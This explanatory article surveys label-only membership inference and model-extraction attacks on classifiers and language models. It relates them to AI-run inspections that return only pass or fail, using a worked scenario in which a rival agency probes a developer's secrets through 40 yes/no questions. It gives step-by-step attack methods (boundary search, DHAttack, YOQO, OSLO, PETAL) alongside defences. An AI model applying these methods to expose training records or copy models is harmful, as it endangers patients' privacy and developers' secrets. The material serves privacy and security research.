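# What Label-Only Membership Inference and Model Extraction Show About Leakage Through Inspection Verdicts

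## What are label-only attacks, and why compare them with inspection verdicts?

A label-only attack uses only the label, or category, that a machine-learning model returns for each input to learn something confidential about the model. For example, an attacker might send emails to a spam filter and use its answers, "spam" or "not spam", to infer which emails the owner used to build it. More recently, people who design inspections of AI developers have proposed a similar arrangement, in which an inspector examines a developer's confidential model or data and tells the outside world only "pass" or "fail". If a long run of labels can give away a model's training records, a run of verdicts might give away a developer's secrets, and the research on label-only attacks is a natural place to look for an estimate of how much.

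### Classifiers and what they return

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Suppose a hospital has the records of 500 cancer patients who all took the same drug. Each record gives the patient's age, the level of a certain protein in the blood, and whether the drug worked. These 500 records are the training set. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are numbers, until the predictions fit the recorded outcomes about as well as they can. Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, needs only three parameters here, such as a weight of 1 on the protein level, a weight of 0.5 on age in decades, and a constant of −5.

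Suppose a new patient is 60 years old and has a protein level of 3. The model computes 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 − 5 = 1, and the standard formula 1/(1 + e^−t) converts this to a probability of about 0.73 that the drug will fail. The confidence vector is the pair of scores, 0.73 for "fails" and 0.27 for "works". The hard label is the class with the highest score, here "fails", without its score.

A second patient of the same age with a protein level of 2.1 gets a score of 0.1 and a probability of 0.52. Both patients get the hard label "fails", although the model is close to undecided about this one and fairly sure about the other. At this age, the two classes tie when the protein level is exactly 2. The combinations of age and protein level that produce a tie form a straight line called the decision boundary, and the hard label changes when a patient's numbers cross it. The same terms apply to large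 neural networks, which can have billions of parameters instead of three and a much more irregular boundary.

### What an attacker can take

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the attack to machine learning. Against the hospital's model, it could reveal a diagnosis, because everyone in the training set has cancer. The model only predicts how well the drug will work, so an insurer who knows a man's age and protein level from a routine blood test can't use it to diagnose him. But if the insurer can establish that his record was among the 500 in the training set, the insurer learns that he has cancer. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same example to explain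 the harm.

Any useful model teaches its users something about people in general, for example that patients with high protein levels do badly on the drug. This is equally true of patients the hospital never treated, so Shokri and colleagues did not count it as a leak. They looked for what a model reveals about the people in its training set beyond what it reveals about anyone else. On models trained on Texas hospital discharge records, their attack was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) points out that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise a great deal, so clinical models are more exposed than models with millions of training records.

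Shokri's attack needed the confidence vector, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that returning only the hard label does not prevent membership inference. They queried the model with many slightly altered copies of a record and learned enough from the labels to match attacks that use the full confidence vector.

Model extraction attacks try to copy the model itself. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, define the goal as a copy that agrees with the original on close to 100% of inputs. Sometimes the attacker gets the exact parameters, which for the hospital's model would be 1, 0.5 and −5, and sometimes only a copy that behaves like the original. Testing models they had set up in their own accounts, they used confidence values to extract a logistic regression hosted by Amazon with 650 queries in 70 seconds. With labels alone,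 they needed up to 100 times as many queries, but the copies still agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

An owner who charges per query loses that income once a customer has a copy of the model. A criminal with a copy of a spam or fraud filter can privately test messages against it until one gets through. The owner also can't enforce usage limits on a copy. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists harmful fine-tuning (further training for a new purpose) among the things a thief can do with a stolen model.

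In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The accusation is good evidence that companies think large models are worth copying, but rather poor evidence about how much labels leak, because every exchange could return whole paragraphs of text.

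### Why inspections call for secrecy

A developer can face the opposite problem from the hospital when it has to prove something about its model to people who must not see the model. Researchers have worked this problem out furthest for international agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, gives examples of rules that states might adopt, such as testing every frontier model for whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to get, or halting work on a model whose risks look unmanageable. A state that keeps such a rule while its rival secretly breaks it is at a disadvantage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides do better if both cooperate, but cooperation lasts only if each can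 find out when the other cheats.

Inspectors have to examine a developer's systems, but the developer wants to keep much of what is there private, including the model's parameters (its "weights"), its algorithms, its training data and its users' data. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the information that outsiders want as proof is often sensitive itself, or so mixed up with sensitive information that the company cannot easily share it.

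Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and the history of arms control suggests it can make an agreement fail. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because a serious check would have to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, including trade secrets. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors in Iraq because he feared that they would expose how his security apparatus worked and that foreign powers would use the knowledge against him.

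Harack's team also notes that the tradeoff might disappear if a check could demonstrate compliance and reveal nothing else. The verification proposals try to come close to this. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, where agreed tests run on the real data and only the results come out. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complicated properties without leaking secrets, though they add that this depends on AI technology developing favourably. Scher (2026) includes AI review of a developer's code among the 28 verification mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The reviewing system would report only findings that bear on compliance, and human inspectors would never see the proprietary details.

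Baker et al. and Harack et al. call the party under inspection the Prover and the party it has to convince the Verifier. To study leakage, it helps to separate the inspector from the party that receives the result. The *developer* has the secrets, the *inspector* sees them and gives a *verdict* from a short fixed list, and the *counterparty* receives the verdict and may try to learn more from it than the developer intended.

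### An AI model as the trusted third party

The idea of an inspector whom both sides trust is old in cryptography. *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, a March 2025 blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, gives the textbook version. Alice and Bob want to know which of them earns more, but neither wants to reveal their income. They can each tell a third person, who announces the winner, but then that person knows both incomes. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have had protocols that produce the answer without a third person. These work well for comparing two numbers, but they can't answer "which of these two business plans is riskier?", because nobody can write that question down as an exact calculation.

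Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, propose giving the job to a capable AI model in what they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree beforehand on the model, the prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For the income puzzle, the inputs would be two whole numbers and the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second". The environment must be stateless, so that the model keeps no memory of the private data after answering. It must also enforce fixed rules about where information can flow, in a way the parties can verify. The model itself must be trustworthy and good enough at the task.

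One of their examples is a small inspection. A regulator wants to know whether a business keeps its promise not to store passwords unencrypted, and the owner wants to protect the company's secrets. Both approve a prompt that asks whether the business stores private data in a way that would endanger customers after a break-in. The model gets access to the code and the database, and the only possible output is YES or NO.

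Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their environment depends on the model behaving well and the hardware around it being sound, whereas a cryptographic protocol relies on a mathematical argument. They also worry that side channels, such as the time a computation takes or the power it draws, can leak secrets even when the official output doesn't. As a toy test of the model's competence, they asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to check whether three-colourings of small networks were valid, meaning that no two connected points shared a colour. It was right 35% of the time over a thousand random networks.

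That last result is the most dated, since the model was small and is now several generations old. Working prototypes have appeared since Schneier called the whole idea "still mostly science fiction today". They include the systems in *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026), which limits an AI auditor to four possible answers, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026).

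An inspection's output can leak information about the secret even with better models and better hardware. Even the strongest cryptographic protocol of this kind promises only that the parties learn nothing *beyond the output*, and the output must depend on the secret to be useful as an inspection. Duddu and He make the related point that AI models in secure hardware can be protected from every eavesdropper and still leak private inputs through their outputs. Limiting the output to YES or NO prevents most of this leakage for a single question, but it does less against a counterparty who can ask repeatedly.

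### Forty questions for developer A

Suppose developer A has trained a large language model, and B is the verification agency of a rival state. Under an agreement between the two governments, A's training data may contain nothing from an agreed list of weapons documents, its training run may use at most 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its model must score below a set limit on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons. An AI inspector runs in a sealed environment that both sides have examined. It can read A's data, training logs and weights, but it can answer only "yes" or "no", and its operators wipe it afterwards.

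B may put 40 questions to the inspector, the budget Rowstron uses for a session, and sees each answer before writing the next question. Most of B's questions will be the expected ones, such as whether the run exceeded 10^26 operations or whether any document on the list is in the data. But B could also ask whether the data include one particular company's archive, which is membership inference put as a direct question, or whether the model has more than a certain number of parameters. B can also combine the answers with side information, meaning whatever it already knows, such as A's published papers, the behaviour of A's public chatbot, and perhaps a good guess at which datasets A bought.

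How much can B learn about A's secrets from those 40 answers, beyond whether A kept the rules? Can we use label-only attacks to predict this, or do the two cases only seem similar?

The comparison may well fail. The most obvious difference is the number of answers. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used 10,000 queries for some of their results, and the extraction attacks of Tramèr and colleagues took hundreds or thousands even with confidence values, so a budget of 40 answers looks like a tight constraint on B. The two settings also differ in who controls the questions. Anyone with an account can send a public classifier any input, while A can insist on approving B's questions in advance, as the business owner does in the password example.

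The function that produces the answer also differs, which may work against A. A classifier applies one fixed rule to every input, so an attacker can learn about the training data only indirectly, through small effects on the labels. The inspector can read the training data itself, and each new question can be about a different part of it. If A lets B write the questions freely, B can ask directly for what an attacker on a classifier needs thousands of queries to infer.

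## How can class labels alone show that a record was in the training data?

An attacker who can only send inputs to a classifier and see the labels it returns can infer whether a record was in the training data, because models usually do better on the records they trained on than on new ones. A model might classify 95% of its training records correctly but only 70% of new ones. Researchers call this gap overfitting, and most label-only attacks look for signs of it in individual records.

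### The gap attack

The simplest attack takes one query per record. The attacker has a record and knows its true class, for example a patient's age and protein level and the fact that the drug failed. They send the age and protein level to the model and guess that the record was in the training set if the returned label is correct, and that it was not if the label is wrong. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this the gap attack, credit it to a 2018 paper by Yeom and colleagues, and use it as the baseline for judging more sophisticated attacks.

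The attack's accuracy follows from the model's own accuracy. Suppose the attacker tests equal numbers of members and non-members. The guess about a member is right whenever the model classifies that member correctly, so it is right at the rate of the training accuracy. The guess about a non-member is right whenever the model gets that record wrong, which happens at a rate of 1 minus the test accuracy (the accuracy on new records). The average of these two rates is

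accuracy of the attack = 1/2 + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

If a model classifies 100% of its training records correctly and 33% of new ones, the gap is 67 points, and the attack is right 50% of the time plus half the gap, or 83.5%. Choquette-Choo's team measured exactly this accuracy against a neural network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. With no gap, the attack is right half the time, the same as random guessing.

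The attack is less reliable than its 83.5% accuracy suggests. In this example the attacker identifies every member but also flags a third of the non-members, because the model classifies a third of new pictures correctly. If only one candidate in ten is a member, about three quarters of the flagged records are non-members. The attacker can't fix this by being more cautious, because the model's prediction for each record is either right or wrong, leaving no way to rank the records.

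### Distance to the decision boundary

An attacker who sees the confidence vector can rank records by score, because models tend to give higher scores to records they trained on. Choquette-Choo and colleagues replace the score with a measure of how far a record lies from the decision boundary.

For logistic regression, distance to the boundary is an exact substitute for confidence. The hospital's model computes t = 1 × protein + 0.5 × age in decades − 5 and converts t to a confidence. A patient's straight-line distance to the boundary is t divided by the length of the weight vector, √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.118. The 60-year-old with a protein level of 3 has t = 1 and lies 0.89 from the boundary, while the patient with a level of 2.1 has t = 0.1 and lies 0.09 from it. Confidence and distance both rise with t, so they rank all patients for whom the model predicts "fails" in the same order, and any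 cut-off on confidence has an equivalent cut-off on distance.

An attacker can measure the distance to the decision boundary using only labels. At age 60, the model returns "fails" for a protein level of 3 and "works" for a level of 1, so the label must change somewhere in between. Querying the midpoint halves the interval, and ten such queries locate the change to within about 0.002. This gives the distance in only one direction, and the nearest point on the boundary may lie in another. For this patient, the nearest point is at age 56 with a protein level of 2.2.

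Finding the nearest point on the boundary is easy with two inputs, but much harder with the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR picture (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Choquette-Choo and colleagues used an existing algorithm called HopSkipJump, which starts from a random input with a different label and moves along the boundary while reducing the distance to the original picture. They guess "member" if the distance it finds exceeds a threshold. They assign a distance of zero to any record the model misclassifies, so the attack includes the gap attack as a special case. To set the threshold, they run the same procedure on a shadow model, whose members they know because they trained it themselves.

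Nobody has shown that, in deep networks, a record's distance from the decision boundary must be related to the model's confidence. Choquette-Choo and colleagues propose that it is, citing earlier findings that networks behave almost linearly close to the data. The best evidence is that the attack works. Against the CIFAR-100 network, trained on 30,000 pictures, the boundary attack was right 88.0% of the time, and an attack that used the full confidence vector was right 88.1% of the time.

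The gap attack reached 83.5% on this network with one query per picture, so the long search along the boundary added only 4.5 points. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, the boundary attack needed about 2,500 queries per picture to match score-based attacks, which use the confidence vector. Those queries would cost roughly 25 cents per picture at a commercial service's prices.

### Noise, shifts and rotations

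An attacker can estimate the distance with less effort by adding random noise to the record many times and counting how often the label stays the same. In the hospital's model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both inputs would leave the first patient's label unchanged 96% of the time and the second patient's only 57% of the time. For data with yes-or-no entries, such as which products a shopper bought, the attacker flips entries at random instead.

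On CIFAR-10, the noise attack was the best label-only attack below about 300 queries per picture, and the boundary attack overtook it at larger budgets. The noise attack also worked on tables of data when given 10,000 queries. It was right 80.3% of the time on Texas hospital records, against 84.0% for a score-based attack, and 87.4% against 86.1% on shopping records. The gap attack was right only 67.1% of the time on the shopping records, so the extra queries improved accuracy far more there than on CIFAR-100. On Adult, a set of census records with a smaller gap between training and test accuracy (about 17 points), the noise attack scored 58.7%, the same as the gap attack.

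A third attack uses shifted or rotated copies of a picture. Developers often add such copies to the training data, which is called data augmentation, so that the model learns to ignore small changes of position. The attacker sends the original picture with either one copy rotated in each direction or every copy shifted by a total of *d* pixels. The shifted version takes 4*d* + 1 queries. A small classifier, fitted on a shadow model, then uses the pattern of right and wrong labels to guess whether the picture was in the training data. With at most nine queries for the useful shifts, this attack beat the gap attack by three to four points on CIFAR-10.

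Augmentation can narrow the gap between training and test accuracy without reducing leakage. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models on 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures together with their shifted copies, and test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7%. The boundary attack and the score-based attack became weaker. But the attack that queries the model with shifted copies became stronger, because the model had memorised those copies too. It did better against the augmented model than the score-based attack had done against the model trained without augmentation. It worked best when the attacker correctly guessed how many pixels the training copies had been shifted by.

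### Why hiding the scores fails

Before these attacks, a common defence was to disguise a model's scores. MemGuard, which Jia and colleagues published in 2019, changes the confidence vector so that members and non-members look alike, but never changes which class scores highest. For example, it could turn the first patient's 0.73 and 0.27 into 0.55 and 0.45, and the hard label would still be "fails". Choquette-Choo's team calls this kind of defence "confidence masking".

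The researchers built the strongest version of MemGuard, which can change the scores in any way that preserves the label. It cut the score-based attack's accuracy from 84.0% to 50.0% on the Texas records and from 92.6% to 50.0% on a set of location records, which is no better than guessing. The noise attack's accuracy stayed at 80.3% and 89.2%, because it uses only labels, which MemGuard doesn't change.

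The 50.0% was also a misleading measure of privacy. Anyone who receives a disguised confidence vector can still read off the top class and run the gap attack, which was right 73.9% of the time on the Texas records. The score-based attack did worse because researchers had tuned it on shadow models without MemGuard, so it relied on high scores that MemGuard had removed. Choquette-Choo and colleagues therefore suggest suspecting confidence masking whenever a score-based attack does much worse than the gap attack.

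A related defence, adversarial regularisation, trains the model to defeat a membership attack while it learns its main task. Score-based attacks on the defended model came within three points of guessing, but label-only attacks still did much better because the defence had barely narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

The same mistake appears in newer defences. HAMP trains a model to be less confident and then removes all the information in its scores apart from the predicted label. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports a replication in which a label-only attack found 28.5% of members under HAMP while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members. The members in this test were canaries, records that the researchers had planted with deliberately wrong labels. A model that returns that wrong label has almost certainly memorised the record, so canaries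 are much easier to detect than ordinary records. The result still shows that HAMP does not prevent memorisation.

### Defences that worked, and their cost

Only two of the defences that Choquette-Choo's team tested on CIFAR-10 consistently reduced label-only attacks. The first, strong L2 regularisation, penalises large parameters during training, which stops the model from fitting its boundary closely to individual records. The second, differentially private training, usually uses DP-SGD, an algorithm that limits how much any one record can change the parameters at each step and then adds random noise to the change. Most of the other methods, used alone, did not keep the gap attack below 60%.

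Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. An ε of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 6 allows about 400. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed an ε above 100 to keep test accuracy comparable to that of an undefended model, and at that level the guarantee means almost nothing.

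Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measure this trade-off for DHAttack, a newer label-only attack, in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*. They report the share of members the attack finds when it may wrongly flag at most 0.1% of non-members (the true positive rate at a low false positive rate). Random guessing would find 0.1% of members. They also report the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The target was a network trained on CIFAR-10.

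| DP-SGD setting | ε | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Chance of ranking a member above a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 75.6% | 1.56% | 0.718 |
| Limits on each record, no noise | none | 57.5% | 0.83% | 0.706 |
| Noise 0.2 | 1,523 | 58.1% | 0.20% | 0.538 |
| Noise 0.5 | 43 | 48.2% | 0.09% | 0.515 |
| Noise 1 | 6 | 37.7% | 0.12% | 0.502 |

Limiting each record's contribution lowered accuracy by 18 points before any noise was added. The smallest amount of noise lowered it no further and brought the attack close to guessing, but an ε of 1,523 gives no useful privacy guarantee. More noise improved the guarantee but made the classifier nearly useless. A developer who settles for the middle row is relying on one particular attack failing, and a stronger attack might succeed.

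L2 regularisation has a similar drawback. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *You Only Query Once*, raised the penalty in steps on a CIFAR-10 model trained on 2,500 images, and the accuracy of the boundary attack fell from 71.8% to 55.7%. The strongest penalty also made training unstable and lowered test accuracy.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that the best compromise was to train a model first on other, non-private data, then continue with differentially private training on the sensitive records. This reduced leakage with little loss of accuracy, since the model had already learned most of what it needed. The method only helps developers who have suitable public data, and it does not protect the records used in the first stage.

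Another defence, LDL, targets label-only attacks directly. It averages the model's output over noisy copies of each input, so small changes no longer flip the label and the decision boundary is hard to locate. Wu's team found that LDL weakened the boundary attack considerably but did little against their own attack, which doesn't depend on measuring distances.

### From thousands of queries to one

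The boundary attack needed thousands of near-identical queries, which a model's owner could easily notice, and it wrongly flagged too many non-members. When Li and colleagues ran it against CIFAR-10 models with up to 21,000 queries per picture, it never found more than 0.19% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, which is hardly better than guessing. It did fairly well on average, ranking a member above a non-member up to 73% of the time. But an ordinary photograph of a ship may lie far from the boundary in any competent model, so a large distance is weak evidence that the model trained on it.

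DHAttack replaces the comparison between pictures with a comparison of each picture to itself. It works as follows.

1. The attacker trains shadow models, 256 by default, on data like the target's but without the picture in question.
2. They blend the picture towards a completely white image in equal steps, 30 by default, and count how many steps each shadow model takes before it changes its label.
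3. They put the same blends to the target model and count again.
4. They compare the target's count with the spread of counts among the shadow models.

Suppose the shadow models, which weren't trained on the picture, stop returning "ship" after 9 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2, but the target model keeps returning "ship" until step 14. That is 2.5 standard deviations above the shadow models' average, so the attacker concludes that the target was probably trained on the picture. The direction towards white has to be the same for all the models, but it needn't be the shortest way to the boundary, so the attacker can skip the search for the shortest way, which takes many queries.

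Against three networks, DHAttack found between 1.56% and 2.93% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, using 30 to 50 queries per picture. The best earlier attack found 0.34%. The standard form of DHAttack also makes 20,000 queries once at the start to label the data for the shadow models. In one test, skipping this step lowered the share of members found only slightly, from 1.56% to 1.38%. Replacing the 256 shadow models with a single one lowered it to 0.32%.

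Wu and colleagues had already reduced the number of queries to one with an attack called YOQO. When a model trains on a new record, its decision boundary moves slightly away from that record, which changes the labels of inputs between the old and new boundaries. Wu's team calls this region the improvement area. An attacker can tell from the label of a single input in this area whether the target model trained on the record.

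In YOQO, the attacker trains 16 models with the record in their training data and 16 without it, then searches for an altered version of the record that the first group assigns to the true class and the second group to the runner-up class. On a CIFAR-10 model with 2,500 training images, YOQO was right 81.7% of the time with a single query. The boundary attack needed more than 20,000 queries to reach 81.4%, and the gap attack reached 67.9%.

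Training 16 new models for every record takes a lot of computation. A lighter version uses only models trained without the record, which the attacker can reuse, and keeps the altered input close to the original. It was right 79.2% of the time. On shopping records, both versions did worse than the boundary attack, at 68.3% and 70.0% against 74.2%. Like the gap attack, YOQO returns one yes or no per record, with no obvious way to make it more cautious. Li and colleagues found that it identified 0.17% to 0.18% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, so it shares the boundary attack's other weakness.

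### OSLO

*OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) combines the single query with a separate standard for each record. The attack trains shadow models of several designs on pictures that resemble the target's training data but don't overlap with it. It uses some of these, the source models, to find the direction in which to alter a picture so that a classifier gets it wrong, and the others, the validation models, to determine when to stop.

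For each picture, the attacker increases the alteration in small steps until the validation models' confidence in the true class falls below a chosen threshold. The alteration should then be just large enough to fool a model that never trained on the picture. The attacker sends the altered picture to the target model once. A wrong label is expected for a non-member. If the label is still right, the alteration has failed to fool the target but would have fooled an ordinary model, so the attacker guesses "member". Lowering the threshold makes the alterations larger, so fewer non-members keep their correct label. The attacker can therefore choose how cautious to be, which YOQO does not allow.

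Peng and colleagues compared the attacks on a single CIFAR-10 network, using a test with equal numbers of members and non-members. They measured precision, the share of records identified as members that really are members. For each attack, they took the highest precision it could reach while finding more than 1% of the members. The transfer attack in the table comes from *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020). The attack uses the target model to label a set of similar pictures, trains a shadow model on them, and runs a score-based attack on the shadow model.

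| Attack | Queries per record | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | none (one per picture in the shadow data) | 60.9% |
| Random noise | about 700 | 61.3% |
| Boundary, with HopSkipJump | about 6,000 | 64.5% |
| Shifted or rotated copies | about 10 | 69.2% |
| Boundary, with a newer search algorithm | about 6,000 | 71.4% |
| OSLO | 1 | 96.2% |

OSLO's 96.2% precision means that nearly all the records it flagged were members, but it found only about 5% of the members. On CIFAR-100, it found 18.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.7% for the best earlier attack. At a 0.1% false positive rate, it found 6.7%, compared with 0.3%. The 0.1% figures are rather fragile because the test used 1,000 non-members, so that rate allows only one false positive. The 1% figures are based on ten false positives, and OSLO's lead there is large enough that chance is an unlikely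 explanation.

The validation models were essential. Without them, Peng's team altered every picture by the same amount, and at a middling amount the attack found 2.3% of members and wrongly flagged 1.4% of non-members. Sending several altered versions of each picture instead of one brought no significant improvement, and only the most heavily altered version affected the guess.

### Shadow models in place of queries

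In the boundary attack, the attacker queries the target model to find its boundary. An OSLO attacker instead uses shadow models on their own computers to work out in advance where the boundary would probably lie if the record had not been in the training data. The attacker uses these models to look for an input that a model trained on the record would label differently from a model trained without it. Membership is a yes-or-no matter, so if the attacker finds such an input, the target model's label for it can in principle settle the question.

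This changes how much protection a query limit offers. Suppose a counterparty such as B could submit 40 inputs to a small image classifier. The boundary attack needs about 2,500 queries per picture, so it could not finish testing even one, while OSLO could test 40. *Discard the Dross and Select the Essential* (2026) proposes making better use of limited queries by ranking the candidate records beforehand and querying only those on which existing attacks are likely to work.

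*LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) instead uses the target model's hard labels to train a copy, then runs the boundary attack on the copy, which needs no further queries to the target. On shopping, location and hospital records, the attack's accuracy on the copy was within one percentage point of its accuracy on the original. Training the copy took about as many queries as attacking 1% of the training records directly. That can still be up to a million queries (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026, *XposedMIA*), so the approach saves queries only for an attacker who wants to test a great many records, and an inspection with 40 questions would rule it out.

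Hamdache and colleagues also object to the preparation OSLO needs, which in its CIFAR experiments included 25,000 pictures similar to the target's training data. Peng's team acknowledges this limitation. Similar data seem to help without being strictly necessary, at least for DHAttack. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker pictures from a different source, the share of members found on one network fell from 1.56% to 0.86%, which was still higher than any earlier attack achieved with pictures from the same source as the target's training data.

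Hamdache's own attack, XposedMIA, uses no shadow models, but it needs an explanation as well as a label. Some services return one with each decision, for example the smallest change to a loan application that would have turned a refusal into an approval. The size of that change is almost exactly the distance to the decision boundary, which a label-only attacker needs thousands of queries to estimate. XposedMIA used about 30 records of known membership to set a threshold, then one query for each record it tested, and reached success rates of up to 0.95.

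An attacker may not need the label. Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, measured the electricity that small devices drew while running a classifier and inferred membership from those measurements alone. Their attack beat a label-only attack in 11 of 16 set-ups. The attacker needs physical access to the device and a second, identical device to practise on, so the attack threatens wearable sensors more than models in guarded data centres. It is a working example of the side channels that worry Shumailov and colleagues.

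### Overfitted test models and the dispute about harm

Nearly all of these results come from small models that overfit badly. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks classified 99% to 100% of their training pictures correctly, but only 66% to 76% of new ones. Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted their models, which reached nearly 100% accuracy on training records and 54% to 66% on new ones. Few companies would deploy such models, and the attacks are weaker when the gap between training and new-data accuracy is smaller. At a 0.1% false positive rate, DHAttack found 0.68% of members on a network with a gap of 8 points, and only 0.16% on another with a gap of 7 points. Attacks on large language models are a separate question.

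Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argue more generally against treating membership inference as a serious danger. They reviewed 13 influential attacks, most with access to scores, across 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They asked whether the target model was reasonably free of overfitting (a gap of at most 10 points between training and test accuracy), whether it was accurate enough that someone might use it, whether the attack was reliable, and whether the attacker had the resources to run it. No attack passed all four tests on any dataset. Of the 37 combinations where overfitting could be measured, 27 had a gap above 10 points.

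Their test of reliability is the one that matters most for label-only attacks. Researchers usually test on equal numbers of members and non-members, but in practice most candidates are not members. If a share *p* of the candidates are members, the precision of an attack is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Jebreel and colleagues set *p* to 10% and require a precision of at least 95%. They did not review OSLO, but the formula applies to it. With 6.7% of members found at a 0.1% false positive rate, its precision would be about 88%, so it fails. If only 1% of the candidates were members, about 60% of its accusations would be false.

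Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership seldom reveals a secret. Unless the training data cover an entire population, someone else may share the details the attacker knows, so the person can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data do cover everyone, membership reveals nothing new. This seems right for an attacker who wants to learn some further fact from a record. It is less convincing for the hospital's model, where everyone in the training set has cancer and membership itself reveals the diagnosis, a case they recognise. They conclude that the accuracy developers give up for differential privacy is mostly wasted. This is a reasonable position for a hospital that can't accept losing even one point of diagnostic accuracy, but it depends on later attacks staying as weak on well-trained models as the reviewed ones.

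Deniability also protects a developer less than it protects a patient. A counterparty like B may only want to know whether A trained on a particular company's archive, and it can combine weak evidence from many documents to find out. Suppose B tests 40 items from the archive, using one label for each, with an attack that performs as well as OSLO did on CIFAR-100, detecting 7% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. If the items were in the training data, B would expect the attack to flag two or three, and the chance of at least one flag would be 94%. If they weren't, the chance of even one would be 4%. These figures assume that errors on different items are independent, which is optimistic for documents from a single source.

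The computation needed to prepare an attack is a better protection for A. Jebreel and colleagues count any attack that needs two or more extra models as computationally demanding, which seems too strict when the models are small enough to train in minutes. But training extra models is a serious obstacle when the target took 10^26 operations to train. OSLO's shadow models had as much training data as their target, and if B needed the same ratio, it would have to do several training runs on the scale of A's before making its first query.

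## How well does label-only membership inference work on large language models?

Label-only membership inference works poorly on the data used to pre-train a large language model, and considerably better on the smaller sets used later to fine-tune it. In pre-training, the model learns from a huge collection of documents, usually seeing each one only once or a few times. Fine-tuning, which specialises the model, is shorter and uses a small set of examples, such as questions and answers for a medical assistant. The model often sees each of these examples several times. Most attacks on language models don't use shadow models, which few attackers have the resources to train.

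### Generated text as a label

A language model resembles a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The token probabilities correspond to the confidence vector, and the chosen token to the hard label. In research on language models, "label-only" therefore means that the attacker sees the generated text but no probabilities. Many commercial services return only the text.

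Label-only attacks can give the attacker very different amounts of information. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so 40 verdicts carry at most 40 bits. A single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to log₂(50,000), or about 15.6 bits, so a page of 500 tokens can carry up to about 7,800. English is fairly predictable, so a real page carries less than that, but still far more than 40 bits. An attack that succeeds on generated text could easily fail on verdicts.

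### Estimating probabilities from generated words

The label-only attacks on image classifiers do not transfer well to large language models. Searching for the decision boundary makes little sense for generated text, because changing one input token can change the next token whether or not the model trained on the text. Tang and colleagues adapted the random-noise idea for fine-tuned models. Their attack gives the model the opening of a document and several altered versions of it, for example with 15% of the words swapped with their neighbours, and checks how closely each continuation matches the document's real one.

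He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, tried three versions of this attack on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Their AUC (the chance of ranking a member above a non-member) was between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing. They give two reasons. A pre-trained model handles new text almost as well as its training text, so members lie only slightly further from the boundary than non-members, and changing whole words is too crude to measure such a small difference.

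Their own attack, PETAL, tries to recover the missing probabilities. A model should give higher probabilities to the tokens of a text it trained on than to those of a new one. The usual measure of this is perplexity, e raised to the average of −log *p* over the text's tokens, which should be lower for the training text. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely choices.

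An attacker who sees only generated text can't compute this directly. Suppose the text reads "The patient took aspirin". If the model continues "The patient took" with "ibuprofen", it probably gave "aspirin" a fairly high probability as well. If it continues with "photographs", it probably didn't. PETAL uses this similarity in meaning to estimate the probability of the actual word.

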